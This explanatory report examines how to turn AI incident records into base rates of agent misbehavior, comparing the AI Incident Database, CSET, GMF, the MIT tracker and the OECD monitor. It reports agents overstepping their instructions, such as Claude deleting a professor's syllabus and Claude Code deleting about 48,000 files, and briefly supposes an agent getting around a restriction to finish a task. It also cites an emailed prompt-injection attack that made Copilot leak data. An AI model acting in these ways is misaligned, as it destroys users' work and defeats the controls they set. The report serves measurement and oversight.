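# Incident classes and base rates for AI agent misbehavior

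## What it takes to turn incident records into a rate

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, over several steps, toward a goal that someone else has set. The tools may be a web browser, a command line, an email account or a folder of documents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, agents are usually built from a general-purpose model and code called scaffolding, which connects the model to its tools and lets it plan, remember and act with much less human oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalog of deployed agents, covers systems that make consequential decisions without continuous user input and break large goals into smaller ones. In practice these systems need write access to a computer, so an agent that goes wrong can delete files as well as give a bad answer, as a chatbot might.

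Databases, AI developers and researchers have recorded thousands of cases in which AI systems, including agents, did something harmful or unauthorized. The rate of agent misbehavior is the fraction of all agent runs in which the agent does something it shouldn't. That rate can't be calculated from incident records alone, however many there are.

### Misbehavior, misuse and attacks

On November 4, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was renumbering pages for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, when it deleted his fall syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox kept old versions that Claude could not access.

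Agent misbehavior is an action that goes beyond or against what the people the agent works for authorized, and that no attacker caused. This excludes misuse, in which a person asks for something harmful and the agent obeys, for instance by writing targeted phishing emails for a fraudster. It also excludes attacks, in which an outsider slips instructions into material that the agent reads. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a case in which security researchers emailed malicious instructions to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

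News stories often combine misbehavior with misuse, but a rate that pools the two has a denominator that fits neither. Misbehavior can occur in any ordinary piece of work, so a developer can, at least in principle, count the opportunities for it. The opportunities for misuse are people's attempts at it, which are harder to count. As Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, attackers don't declare what they are doing, and their failed attacks go unreported.

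### Base rate, exposure and counting unit

A base rate is the number of events of a defined class divided by the exposure, meaning the opportunities for such an event to happen. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, explains why the division matters. If reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. These explanations call for very different policies, but the count is the same in every case.

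For agents, the most natural measure of exposure is the run, one execution of an agent on a task from start to stop. Sessions, single actions and hours of operation are also possible, and the choice changes the rate. Suppose agents wrongly delete files 100 times in 10 million runs, and a run contains 50 actions on average (invented figures). The rate is 1 per 100,000 runs, or 1 per 5 million actions. Both are correct, but the second makes the deletions seem much rarer. Santoro finds the same ambiguity in hospitals, where the denominator could be every output of an AI system, every clinical decision informed by an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter during which an AI system was running.

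The numerator also needs a counting unit, which is whatever adds one to the count: a run, an agent, a victim, a campaign, a news story or a database record. Cross describes another deletion, from September 2026, in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code removed about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds after being told to change only a test copy. That adds one to the count if the unit is a run, but about 48,000 if it is a file. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* also covered Baude's case, so counting stories would give two incidents where counting runs gives one.

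A coding scheme, the written rules and categories people use to include, separate and label events, should cover such cases. A good scheme would also settle whether Baude's case counts as a realized harm, because the files vanished, or a near miss, because they came back.

### Four factors behind every count

Mengesha and colleagues observe that a raw count mixes three things: the frequency of harm per unit of exposure, the scale of deployment, and the propensity of people to observe and report incidents. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, give the same three. For agents it helps to split the last one, because noticing an event and telling outsiders about it are separate steps, often with different people in charge of them. The result is an identity with four factors:

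**expected records = exposure × events per unit of exposure × share detected × share reported and admitted**

The share detected is the fraction of events that somebody recognizes as an agent's doing. The share reported and admitted is the fraction of those detected events that reach a collection and pass its inclusion rule. Mengesha and colleagues divide the process more finely, into six filters. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and disclose it. The report must then reach a database and fall within its scope. The biases at these stages multiply, so if each filter let through half of what reached it, one event in 64 would end up as a record.

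An invented example shows how this affects a trend. In the first year, agents carry out 10 million runs and misbehave in one out of every 100,000. In the second year, the agents are the same, but people use them four times as much, and a detected event is twice as likely to enter a collection.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10 million | 40 million |
| Events per run | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
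| Events | 100 | 400 |
| Share detected | 20% | 20% |
| Detected events | 20 | 80 |
| Share of these reported and admitted | 10% | 20% |
| Records | 2 | 16 |

The count rises eightfold even though the agents are no worse. If they had become twice as reliable over the same period, the collection would still have grown from 2 records to 8.

Working backward from records to events is harder still. Suppose an analyst has the 2 records from the first year and knows the number of runs, but can only guess at the two shares. If observers detect half of all events and half of those become records, there were 8 events. If the shares are 5% and 2%, there were 2,000. The rate could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 1.25 million runs to 1 in 5,000, a 250-fold range. Chance adds more uncertainty, because the identity gives only the expected number of records. When that number is 2 and events occur independently,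 about one year in seven will produce no records.

If both shares stayed constant, an analyst could still read the trend by comparing the growth of the count with the growth of exposure, but there is little reason to expect that they will. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes two opposite effects on the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories. Public attention brings in more reports just when use is growing, which creates a spurious link between use and incidents. But as AI becomes routine, each failure attracts less coverage. The paper's guess is that underreporting has a much larger effect. In the example above, the share reported would then fall from 10% to perhaps 5%, and fourfold use would yield 4 records instead of 16.

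The identity also assumes that each event produces at most one record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that one product can generate many incidents and that repositories may record related events separately. Duplicates inflate the count, and we can't assume that missed events lower it by the same amount.

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where a news-based count of incidents can be checked against a more complete record. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. From January 2019 to February 2025, the state received up to 22 reports a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month. The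 two series were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 means perfect agreement), and they still matched poorly after allowing for delays of up to six months in news coverage. A count of newsworthy collisions is therefore a poor guide to all collisions, partly because newspapers seldom cover minor ones, such as a scraped bumper, that companies must report to the state.

Dividing incidents by miles driven turned the counts into a rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents was essentially flat, while incidents per million miles trended downward. The trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so it doesn't establish that the cars became safer, but without mileage data it could not have been tested at all.

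### What a class of events must satisfy

A class of agent misbehavior can have a base rate only if it meets four requirements.

1. It has an inclusion rule that two coders, working separately, apply alike.
2. It has a counting unit, so that everyone knows what adds one.
3. It has an exposure that matches the unit and covers the same agents and the same period.
4. The chance of detecting an event, should one occur, is known at least roughly.

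The field has not agreed on what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes among its problems when a single incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments. In existing collections, the editors decide. Mengesha and colleagues found that some entries in the AI Incident Database each covered hundreds of instances of a harm, while others covered only one.

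Matching the exposure means counting only opportunities in which the event was possible. For "runs in which the agent deleted a file without permission", the denominator is runs in which the agent could delete files. Including runs by an agent with read-only access makes every other agent look safer. The kind of exposure also determines which calculation to use. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor the safety of medicines, recommends a binomial calculation when the denominator is a number of patients and a Poisson calculation when it is patient-years. Similarly, a binomial calculation suits agent runs, because each run either contains the event or doesn't, and a Poisson calculation suits hours of operation, because the event can happen several times in an hour.

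Estimating the chance that an incident is detected is the hardest requirement for collections of public reports to meet. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogs agent failures by sampling public disclosures instead of agent runs, so it does not estimate incidence from any of its counts. Developers are in a much better position because they have logs, but they still have to find the incidents in them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers only incidents that were noticed, so the monitors' true miss rate could be higher.

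The drug safety field has dealt with this problem for much longer. The same guide suggests multiplying the observed cases by up to 10 as a sensitivity check for underreporting. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance explicitly advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs, and doctors' reports are, if anything, more orderly than news stories about AI agents.

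### Cohen's kappa

Whether two coders apply a rule alike is something one can measure. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but coders who merely guess will also agree some of the time. The statistician Jacob Cohen devised a correction for this, known as Cohen's kappa:

**κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)**

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that the numerator is how far the coders' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is how far perfect agreement would exceed it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

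Suppose that two coders each read the same 100 incident reports and decide whether the report describes agent misbehavior (again with invented numbers).

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 5 | 5 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 85 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 reports, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.90. Each rater answers yes 10% of the time. By chance, both would say yes in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases and no in 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

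If two coders review the same 100 reports and each counts 10 incidents, but only 5 are on both lists, they still agree on 90 percent of the reports, including 85 that both rejected. The numerator is 5 if it includes only reports that both coders accepted and 15 if it includes reports that either accepted, so any rate based on it can vary threefold. Percent agreement will be inflated in real collections too, because most incident reports are not about agent misbehavior and are easy to reject.

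The threshold for an acceptable kappa is a convention. On a widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, considers this far too lenient for health research and treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate. Similar percent agreement can give very different kappas. McHugh works through a case in which 94% agreement gives a kappa of 0.85, and cites another in which 94.2% agreement gives only 0.555. Kappa can also understate agreement between trained coders, because it assumes that coders guess independently of each other, and trained coders may hardly guess at all. McHugh advises reporting both kappa and percent agreement.

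Kappa can also measure agreement between data series instead of people. Abraham and colleagues sorted each month of self-driving incidents into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once using the AI Incident Database and once using California's collision reports. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Kappa was 0.062, meaning almost no agreement beyond chance.

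### The rule of three

If a developer reads 10,000 transcripts (the written logs of runs) and finds no unauthorized deletions, the result puts an upper limit on the rate of such deletions but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

If n independent runs produce no events, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the chance of an event in a single run is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. To derive it, let p be the chance of an event in a single run, so the chance of no events in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no events. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson apply the rule to a hospital that moved 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and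 saw no harm, which means the risk could still be as high as 3%. They add that the rule needs at least 30 observations.

For the developer with 10,000 clean transcripts, the ceiling is 3 in 10,000. That is a weak result if the event is as rare as in the earlier example, because at a true rate of 1 in 100,000, about nine in ten samples of 10,000 runs would contain no incidents. Lowering the ceiling to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean runs.

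The ceiling is a worst case, so it makes a poor best guess. When no incidents occur in n runs, Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n) as an estimate, which is 1 in 25,000 for 10,000 runs. They also warn that combining several such ceilings makes the result even more pessimistic. In small drug trials, the rule can make a side effect that nobody saw look more common than it really is.

Both the ceiling and the best guess depend on whether the search could have found the event. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The adjustment is simple if the chance of detection is known. A monitor that catches 20% of events and flags none in n runs supports a ceiling of 3/(0.2n), or 15/n, which is five times the unadjusted ceiling of 3/n. It is harder to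 correct for runs that are not independent. Ten thousand runs of one agent on one task, with the same instructions and files, are closer to a single trial repeated than to 10,000 separate trials, and finding no events in them supports no ceiling for the varied work that people give agents outside the test.

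## The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), both compile their records from news reports. Human editors decide what counts as one incident in the AIID, while the OECD uses language models for this. Both collections cover AI of every kind, from self-driving cars to deepfakes, so estimating a rate of agent misbehavior requires first finding the cases that involve agents and then checking whether their count is a usable numerator.

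### From a news story to an incident number

Anyone can send the AIID a news story, court filing or other public document, which enters the database as a report. An editor works out which event the report describes, then either adds the report to an existing incident or opens a new, numbered one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record what their sources claim and don't investigate every claim themselves.

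To open a new incident, an editor needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, a harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The AI counts as a cause if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. A leak of data collected for an AI project is therefore out of scope if an ordinary access error exposed the data. The threshold for harm is low. A court filing with invented citations can qualify even if the lawyers later correct it, but a chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people does not qualify unless something serious follows.

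Later reports on the same event, such as a second newspaper's story, a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry, go under the same incident number. Cross's account of how Claude deleted William Baude's syllabus would therefore share a number with the Tom's Hardware story about it. This removes much of the double counting in a tally of news stories. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the collection when it held more than 3,000 reports on over 750 incidents, or roughly four per incident. By September 2026, the incident numbers on the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1,697.

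A near harm occurs when an AI system helps start a chain of events that could easily have caused harm, but something outside the system stops it. One example is a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. The event usually doesn't count if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

This rule leaves out many events that a rate of agent misbehavior should include. If an agent starts deleting the wrong folder, the event can count as a near harm when a user notices and stops it, but it usually doesn't count when the agent's own software blocks the deletion. A developer that improved its permission checks would therefore see fewer records even if its agent tried to delete the wrong files just as often. The rule is reasonable for a database of harm, but we can't use the count to measure how often agents attempt things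 they shouldn't.

The AIID puts reports of a risk without an event in a separate category, called issues. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the category after such reports had piled up in the review queue. One of its examples is the finding that small changes to a street sign can fool a machine-learning system, which was not an incident because nobody had exploited the weakness. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to leave out, as a rule, benchmark failures and errors that stay inside testing or private drafting. The AIID will therefore normally have no incident for an agent whose developer catches it deleting files in a test environment.

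McGregor and colleagues also introduced the variant, a distinct event that shares its AI system, causes and type of harm with a known incident. They expected generative models to cause an almost vertical rise in new incidents, and they wanted to collect many examples of the same failure for safety testing. Variants suit that purpose, but they make the number of incidents a poor guide to the number of failures. If an agent wrongly deletes files for 500 people, the AIID could hold one incident and 499 variants, though it would probably hold only a handful of variants because hardly anyone would document the rest.

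Editors may also open a new incident when filing a report as a variant would hide distinct actors, places or responses. This leaves them considerable discretion, as with Claude Code's deletion of project files in September 2026 and Claude's deletion of Baude's notes in November. An editor could see different products with different causes and record two incidents, or see one underlying system that destroyed files it should not have touched and record one incident with a variant.

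### Harm spread over time, people and deployments

Some events have no natural boundary. Paeth and colleagues, several of whom edit the database, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the end of the harm is just as hard to date because many children went into foster care. A database could count the scandal as one incident or as one incident per family.

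Repeated failures are a more common problem, and they matter more for agents. Cars of the same model can crash many times, and the reports often lack the technical details needed to distinguish one crash from another. One AIID incident concerns a US regulator's inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues point out that popular language models have millions of monthly users, so even a small probability of a false answer can affect thousands of people. They conclude that a reporting system needs a strategy for handling repeated failures, especially if it is required to record every instance of harm. The AIID is selective, so it can leave most repetitions out.

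Harm to society may not divide into separate events. For example, the AIID includes an incident in which YouTube's recommendation algorithm allegedly showed more election-fraud content to the users most skeptical of the election. It is unclear whether any single viewer was harmed, but the editors included the case because of its possible effect on the public.

Atherton and McGregor allow a coordinated campaign and an event within it to be recorded as separate incidents. A notable deepfake in a disinformation campaign, for example, can have its own record if it has its own date, victim or consequences. The editors link the two records, but a simple count of incident numbers includes both. Campaigns can therefore make the count higher than the number of events, while variants make it lower, and no fixed ratio corrects for either.

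Dates are also a problem, because a rate needs events and exposure from the same period. Editors date an incident by the harmful event if they can, and otherwise by the first known harm. Failing that, they use a lawsuit, the first public report or, as a last resort, the publication date of the main source. Records can also be added years late. In September 2026, the home page featured a knife attack in Zürich from October 2024 and a Kansas police case that a local news station had covered in October 2022. Counting by date of entry puts both in 2026, while counting by incident date means the totals for past years keep changing.

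Even a perfect set of rules would leave some facts unknown. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that outsiders lack, such as the configuration of a company's system, from information that nobody can recover, for instance because someone destroyed the logs. They add that causation is always partly a guess, since it depends on what would have happened if the AI had behaved differently.

### The CSET and GMF taxonomies

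The AIID's core fields name the AI system, its developer, its deployer, and the parties it harmed or nearly harmed. The second version of the editors' guide, dated October 1, 2026, expanded the vocabulary for AI agent systems. Editors tag a system as an AI agent when the evidence shows consequential, multi-step execution through tools, permissions or delegated authority. It isn't enough for a company to call its product an agent, or for the product to have access to tools.

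The system tag for agents is the most direct way to find agent cases in the AIID. Editors don't have to add missing system tags when they change an older record for other reasons, so the tag is probably less complete for earlier years. The tag covers misuse and attacks as well as misbehavior.

Researchers have classified the incidents using more detailed taxonomies, including one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* describes a version of it in which AI harm has four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm event or issue and the system's behavior. An incident in the database that lacks any one of these does not count as AI harm.

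The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* lists the fields that coders fill in. Coders record whether tangible harm (injury, damage or loss) occurred, was imminent, or was possible but not imminent. They code intangible harms, such as discrimination or violations of civil rights, separately. Other fields cover whether the system's makers or users intended the harm, whether customers had the system, and whether the event took place in a test. The fields about tests distinguish tests by developers from tests by users, and controlled conditions from realistic ones, so in principle they could separate a developer's internal events from events in ordinary use.

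The autonomy field has three levels. At level 1 the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight, at level 2 a person watches and can override it in real time, and at level 3 the system only makes suggestions that a person can follow or ignore. The field records how closely people were watching, but not the use of tools or the number of steps, which are what make a system an agent. An agent that works overnight on its own would be at level 1, but so would an unsupervised recommendation algorithm. A search for incidents at levels 1 and 2, with a direct link to harm and no intent to cause it, would return agent misbehavior mixed with car crashes and biased rankings.

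An earlier version, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, came closer to capturing misbehavior because it has a field for the type of failure, which the later version lacks. One value of that field, "specification", means that the system's behavior did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator. Coders applied it to 45 of about 100 incidents, but the label is broad, because a biased hiring tool can also depart from what its designer wanted. Coders also found that 41 incidents had caused harm and 15 were near misses, but they could not tell from public reports which the remaining 44 were.

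Two CSET annotators coded each incident independently before a peer review. According to Paeth and colleagues, clearer definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task. Paeth and colleagues do not report kappa or percent agreement. The database has a taxonomy page for the first annotator alone, so if its public download contains both annotators' answers, a reader could calculate kappa for each field.

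Coverage is a bigger limitation. CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so its data include no agent failures from 2025 or 2026. The coded incidents amount to less than a fifth of the incident numbers the AIID had reached by September 2026.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy describes the technical causes of incidents, while CSET's taxonomy mainly describes harm. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) demonstrates GMF on a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The annotator first identifies the system's goal, translation, from the news report. The annotator then looks up similar incidents, such as gender bias in Google Translate, to see what methods those systems used. Using those incidents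 and some expert knowledge, the annotator infers the method (a neural network) and the likely causes of failure (biased and limited training data).

Each label is either "known", meaning almost certain, or "potential", meaning probable. Annotators also attach the passages that support a label and can explain their reasoning. In the first 12% or so of the database that Pittaras and McGregor covered, labels were split about evenly between the two levels. They take this as evidence that incident reports contain little technical information. Marking the uncertainty is useful, but if half the labels in a failure class were only probable, the count in the numerator of its base rate would be very uncertain.

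GMF helps isolate misbehavior because it focuses on technical failures and doesn't suit deepfakes and other cases in which the AI worked as its user wanted. However, it covered only 188 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote, and the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page shows that these came mostly from an earlier generation of AI. The most common known goals are autonomous driving (37 incidents), face recognition (24) and chatbots (18). Annotators can add new labels at any time, such as "exceeded its permissions". Older incidents would not have the label until someone coded them again, so a trend line would show a jump from zero.

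### The MIT tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has much better coverage because it uses a language model to classify incidents. It is part of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of AI risks, and applies the repository's categories to AIID incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents. This makes the tracker almost an exception to Sidhu and colleagues' observation that no taxonomy covers the full database.

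*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original method. For each incident, the tool made two calls to Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model. In the first call, the model read the raw reports, summarized them, listed the harms and assigned the categories. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm from the structured list of harms alone, because commentary in the news reports had led to wrong ratings. The tool also stored a short justification for every decision so that people could trace mistakes.

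Three fields describe the cause of an incident: entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). Another field assigns one of seven risk domains, which divide into more than 20 subdomains. The severity scale now has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 categories of harm, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the scale cannot isolate near misses.

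The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that about half of all incidents were intentional, but this includes cases where people, not AI systems, intended the harm. The largest domain is malicious actors, and most of that is people using AI for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. For one version of the data, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) reports 567 of 1,498 incidents (38%) under malicious actors and 314 (21%) under AI system safety, failures and limitations. None of the five incidents featured on the AIID's home page in September 2026 was a case of agent misbehavior. Four involved people who had used AI, or were accused of using it, to stalk, abuse or attack others. In the fifth, an AI scribe reportedly added a false claim about drug use to a patient's medical record.

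The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Timeline* shows that the proportion of intentional incidents has risen every year since 2021, as has the proportion caused by humans rather than AI. If misbehavior makes up a smaller share of records, that may just be because there are more deepfakes.

Only 2% of incidents took place before deployment, which would be about 32 out of 1,600. The AIID normally excludes errors that stay inside testing, and outsiders seldom hear of them anyway, so the low figure doesn't show that AI systems rarely go wrong during development.

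For agent misbehavior, the best filter is probably entity "AI", intent "unintentional" and the domain of system failures. It would exclude most scams and deepfakes but keep incidents involving self-driving cars and chatbots that give false answers. The intent field is also hard to apply to agents. Suppose an agent plans a way around a restriction and uses it to finish its task. One coder could call this intentional because the agent planned it, while another could call it unintentional because nobody wanted the result. A filter for unintentional events might therefore miss some of the most worrying cases.

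The evidence on the tool's accuracy is incomplete. The MIT AI Risk Repository states that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. That is encouraging if experts agree often, but the repository gives no figure alongside the claim and refers to a forthcoming article. Overall agreement would also be weak evidence of accuracy on a rare class such as agent misbehavior, as the kappa example in the previous section showed.

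Severity ratings are less reliable. Mylius's spot checks in 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot comparison with expert ratings and warns that language models sometimes invent details or cluster their ratings in a narrow part of the scale.

### The OECD monitor

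The OECD distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards, which the AIID groups together. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. This includes harm to people's health, the operation of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. If a worker stops a dangerous robot before it hurts anyone, the AIID would class the event as an incident, while the OECD would class it as a hazard.

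The OECD's category of hazards also includes much of what the AIID calls issues, and Paeth and colleagues planned to align the two terms. That would make the databases easier to compare, but it wouldn't help analysts estimate a rate, because a count of hazards may mix near misses with general warnings. Analysts can count near misses because each one happens in a particular run, but a warning that agents could delete people's files isn't an event in any run.

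The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor has worked since November 2024. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor retrieves events with AI-related tags. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If they classify the event's summary as an incident but two of its three articles as hazards, the event is labelled a hazard. The label therefore depends on how journalists described the event, and more alarming coverage could change it.

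Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as type of harm, severity and country. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by each outlet's rank in its own country. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten summaries already in the monitor that are most similar to the new one. The model then checks whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, the monitor creates a new record.

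The monitor's clustering can split one event into two records or merge two events into one. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. Coverage of a lawsuit months after an agent's mistake could therefore create a second record, whereas an AIID editor would attach it to the first. Two deletions by the same agent could end up in one record if their summaries look alike. Cross's article describes both Baude's case and the earlier deletion by Claude Code. Because the monitor builds its records from clusters of articles, an event mentioned only in a story about something else may never get its own record.

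A label for autonomy would help in finding incidents that involve agents, but the OECD monitor's current methodology page doesn't describe one. The page lists title, summary, type of harm, severity, affected stakeholders, country and industry, "among others". Autonomy appears only in the OECD's definition of an AI system, as a property that varies between systems. An earlier OECD article, *The OECD AI Incidents Monitor*, explains that the monitor's filters mirror the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems. But without a published rule for assigning levels of autonomy, nobody can check whether two coders would agree. It would also be hard for a model to determine from only three news articles whether a person was supervising an agent when it failed.

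### One deleted syllabus under every scheme

Baude's case is a good test because it is clearly agent misbehavior, but the harm is open to interpretation since Baude recovered the files from Dropbox. The codings in the table are based on each scheme's published rules and did not come from the collections themselves.

| Scheme | Likely coding | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | One incident; system: Claude, AI agent systems; harmed or nearly harmed party: Baude | Whether it is a harm or a near harm |
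| CSET | AI system involved; direct link to harm; no intent to harm; not a test | Whether harm occurred or was only imminent; autonomy level 1 or 2 |
| GMF | Goal: document editing (known); method: transformer (potential) | The cause of failure, which an expert would have to guess |
| MIT tracker | Entity: AI; intent: unintentional; timing: after deployment; domain: system failures | How severe a loss is when the owner gets the files back |
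| OECD monitor | Harm to property; United States | Incident or hazard, depending on how articles treat the recovery |

The recovery causes most of the disagreement. It doesn't affect whether the AIID includes the case, since Dropbox is outside the AI system and the case qualifies as either a harm or a near harm. But it could change which of the OECD's two categories the case falls into. An analyst who adds up "incidents" from the two collections could therefore count Baude's case in one but not the other, although both groups had the same facts.

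The case is misbehavior because Baude authorized one thing and Claude did another, and none of the codings in the table captures that. The AIID, CSET and OECD codings could stay the same if Baude had told Claude to delete the folder and regretted it afterward, or if one of the documents had contained an attacker's hidden instruction to delete files. The MIT tracker might change the entity to "human" in both cases, but this would group a user's mistake with an attack unless the intent field separated them. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* lists a "behaviour type" column in the tracker's exported data, and that column would be a natural place to record that an agent exceeded its instructions.

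For now, the most useful part of an AIID record may be its free text. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to describe the authority that an agent exercised, such as deleting files, sending messages or starting transactions. A reader can compare that with the task, if the news story mentions it. None of these schemes has a separate field for the number of files, the number of steps or the model version. The version matters for a rate because, as Atherton and McGregor warn, a product can change substantially and keep its name.

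### The records as a numerator

A reliable rate needs an inclusion rule that two coders apply the same way. The AIID's rules are more thorough than the OECD's, but editors may set them aside when a strict reading would make a record less accurate. The rules would be easy to test by giving two editors the same few hundred submissions and calculating kappa for whether they include each report and whether they assign it a new incident number. The OECD's models follow a fixed procedure, which probably makes them more consistent than people, but consistency doesn't show that their labels are right. The procedure changed in November 2024, when language models replaced older machine-learning methods. The OECD is recoding earlier events, and until it finishes, a trend across that date may reflect the change in method.

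Editors decide what counts as one incident in the AI Incident Database, while the OECD monitor counts each cluster of articles as one. Neither count can be converted into a number of agent runs without reading the sources. The OECD monitor's volume is also unclear, because its methodology page gives an average of around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

Neither collection measures exposure to agents. The AI Incident Database cites aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. For its agent incidents, the equivalent of passenger miles would be the number of agent runs worldwide that could have led to a public report. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible denominator.

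OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* divides incidents by all AI-related news events and finds that this "relative incidence rate" is stable, although the number of incidents is rising. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* likewise tracks themes such as child safety and cyberattacks by their share of coverage. This is a sensible correction for growing media interest in AI, but the share of AI news events that are incidents doesn't have to follow the risk of using AI. Suppose the monitor analyzes 1,000 AI events a day and finds 10 incidents, and two years later it analyzes 2,000 and finds 20. The share is 1% both times, but incidents per use would have doubled if use had stayed the same and fallen by 80% if use had grown tenfold.

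The chance that an incident is detected is unknown for both collections and varies between incidents. Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English. Claude's deletion of a teacher's syllabus might never have made the news if the teacher had been less prominent. Atherton told TIME that all the reporting worldwide covers only a fraction of what people experience.

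Even with these gaps, the counts can establish a minimum. If an analyst reads the AIID's sources and finds 20 separate, well-documented cases in which an agent deleted files without permission, there were at least 20 such cases. Dividing 20 by an estimate of all relevant runs would give a lower limit for the rate, though the true rate could be much higher. The analyst would have to verify the cases first, because the AIID records allegations, and any false ones would have to be subtracted from the count.

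## Recovering agent failures from general databases

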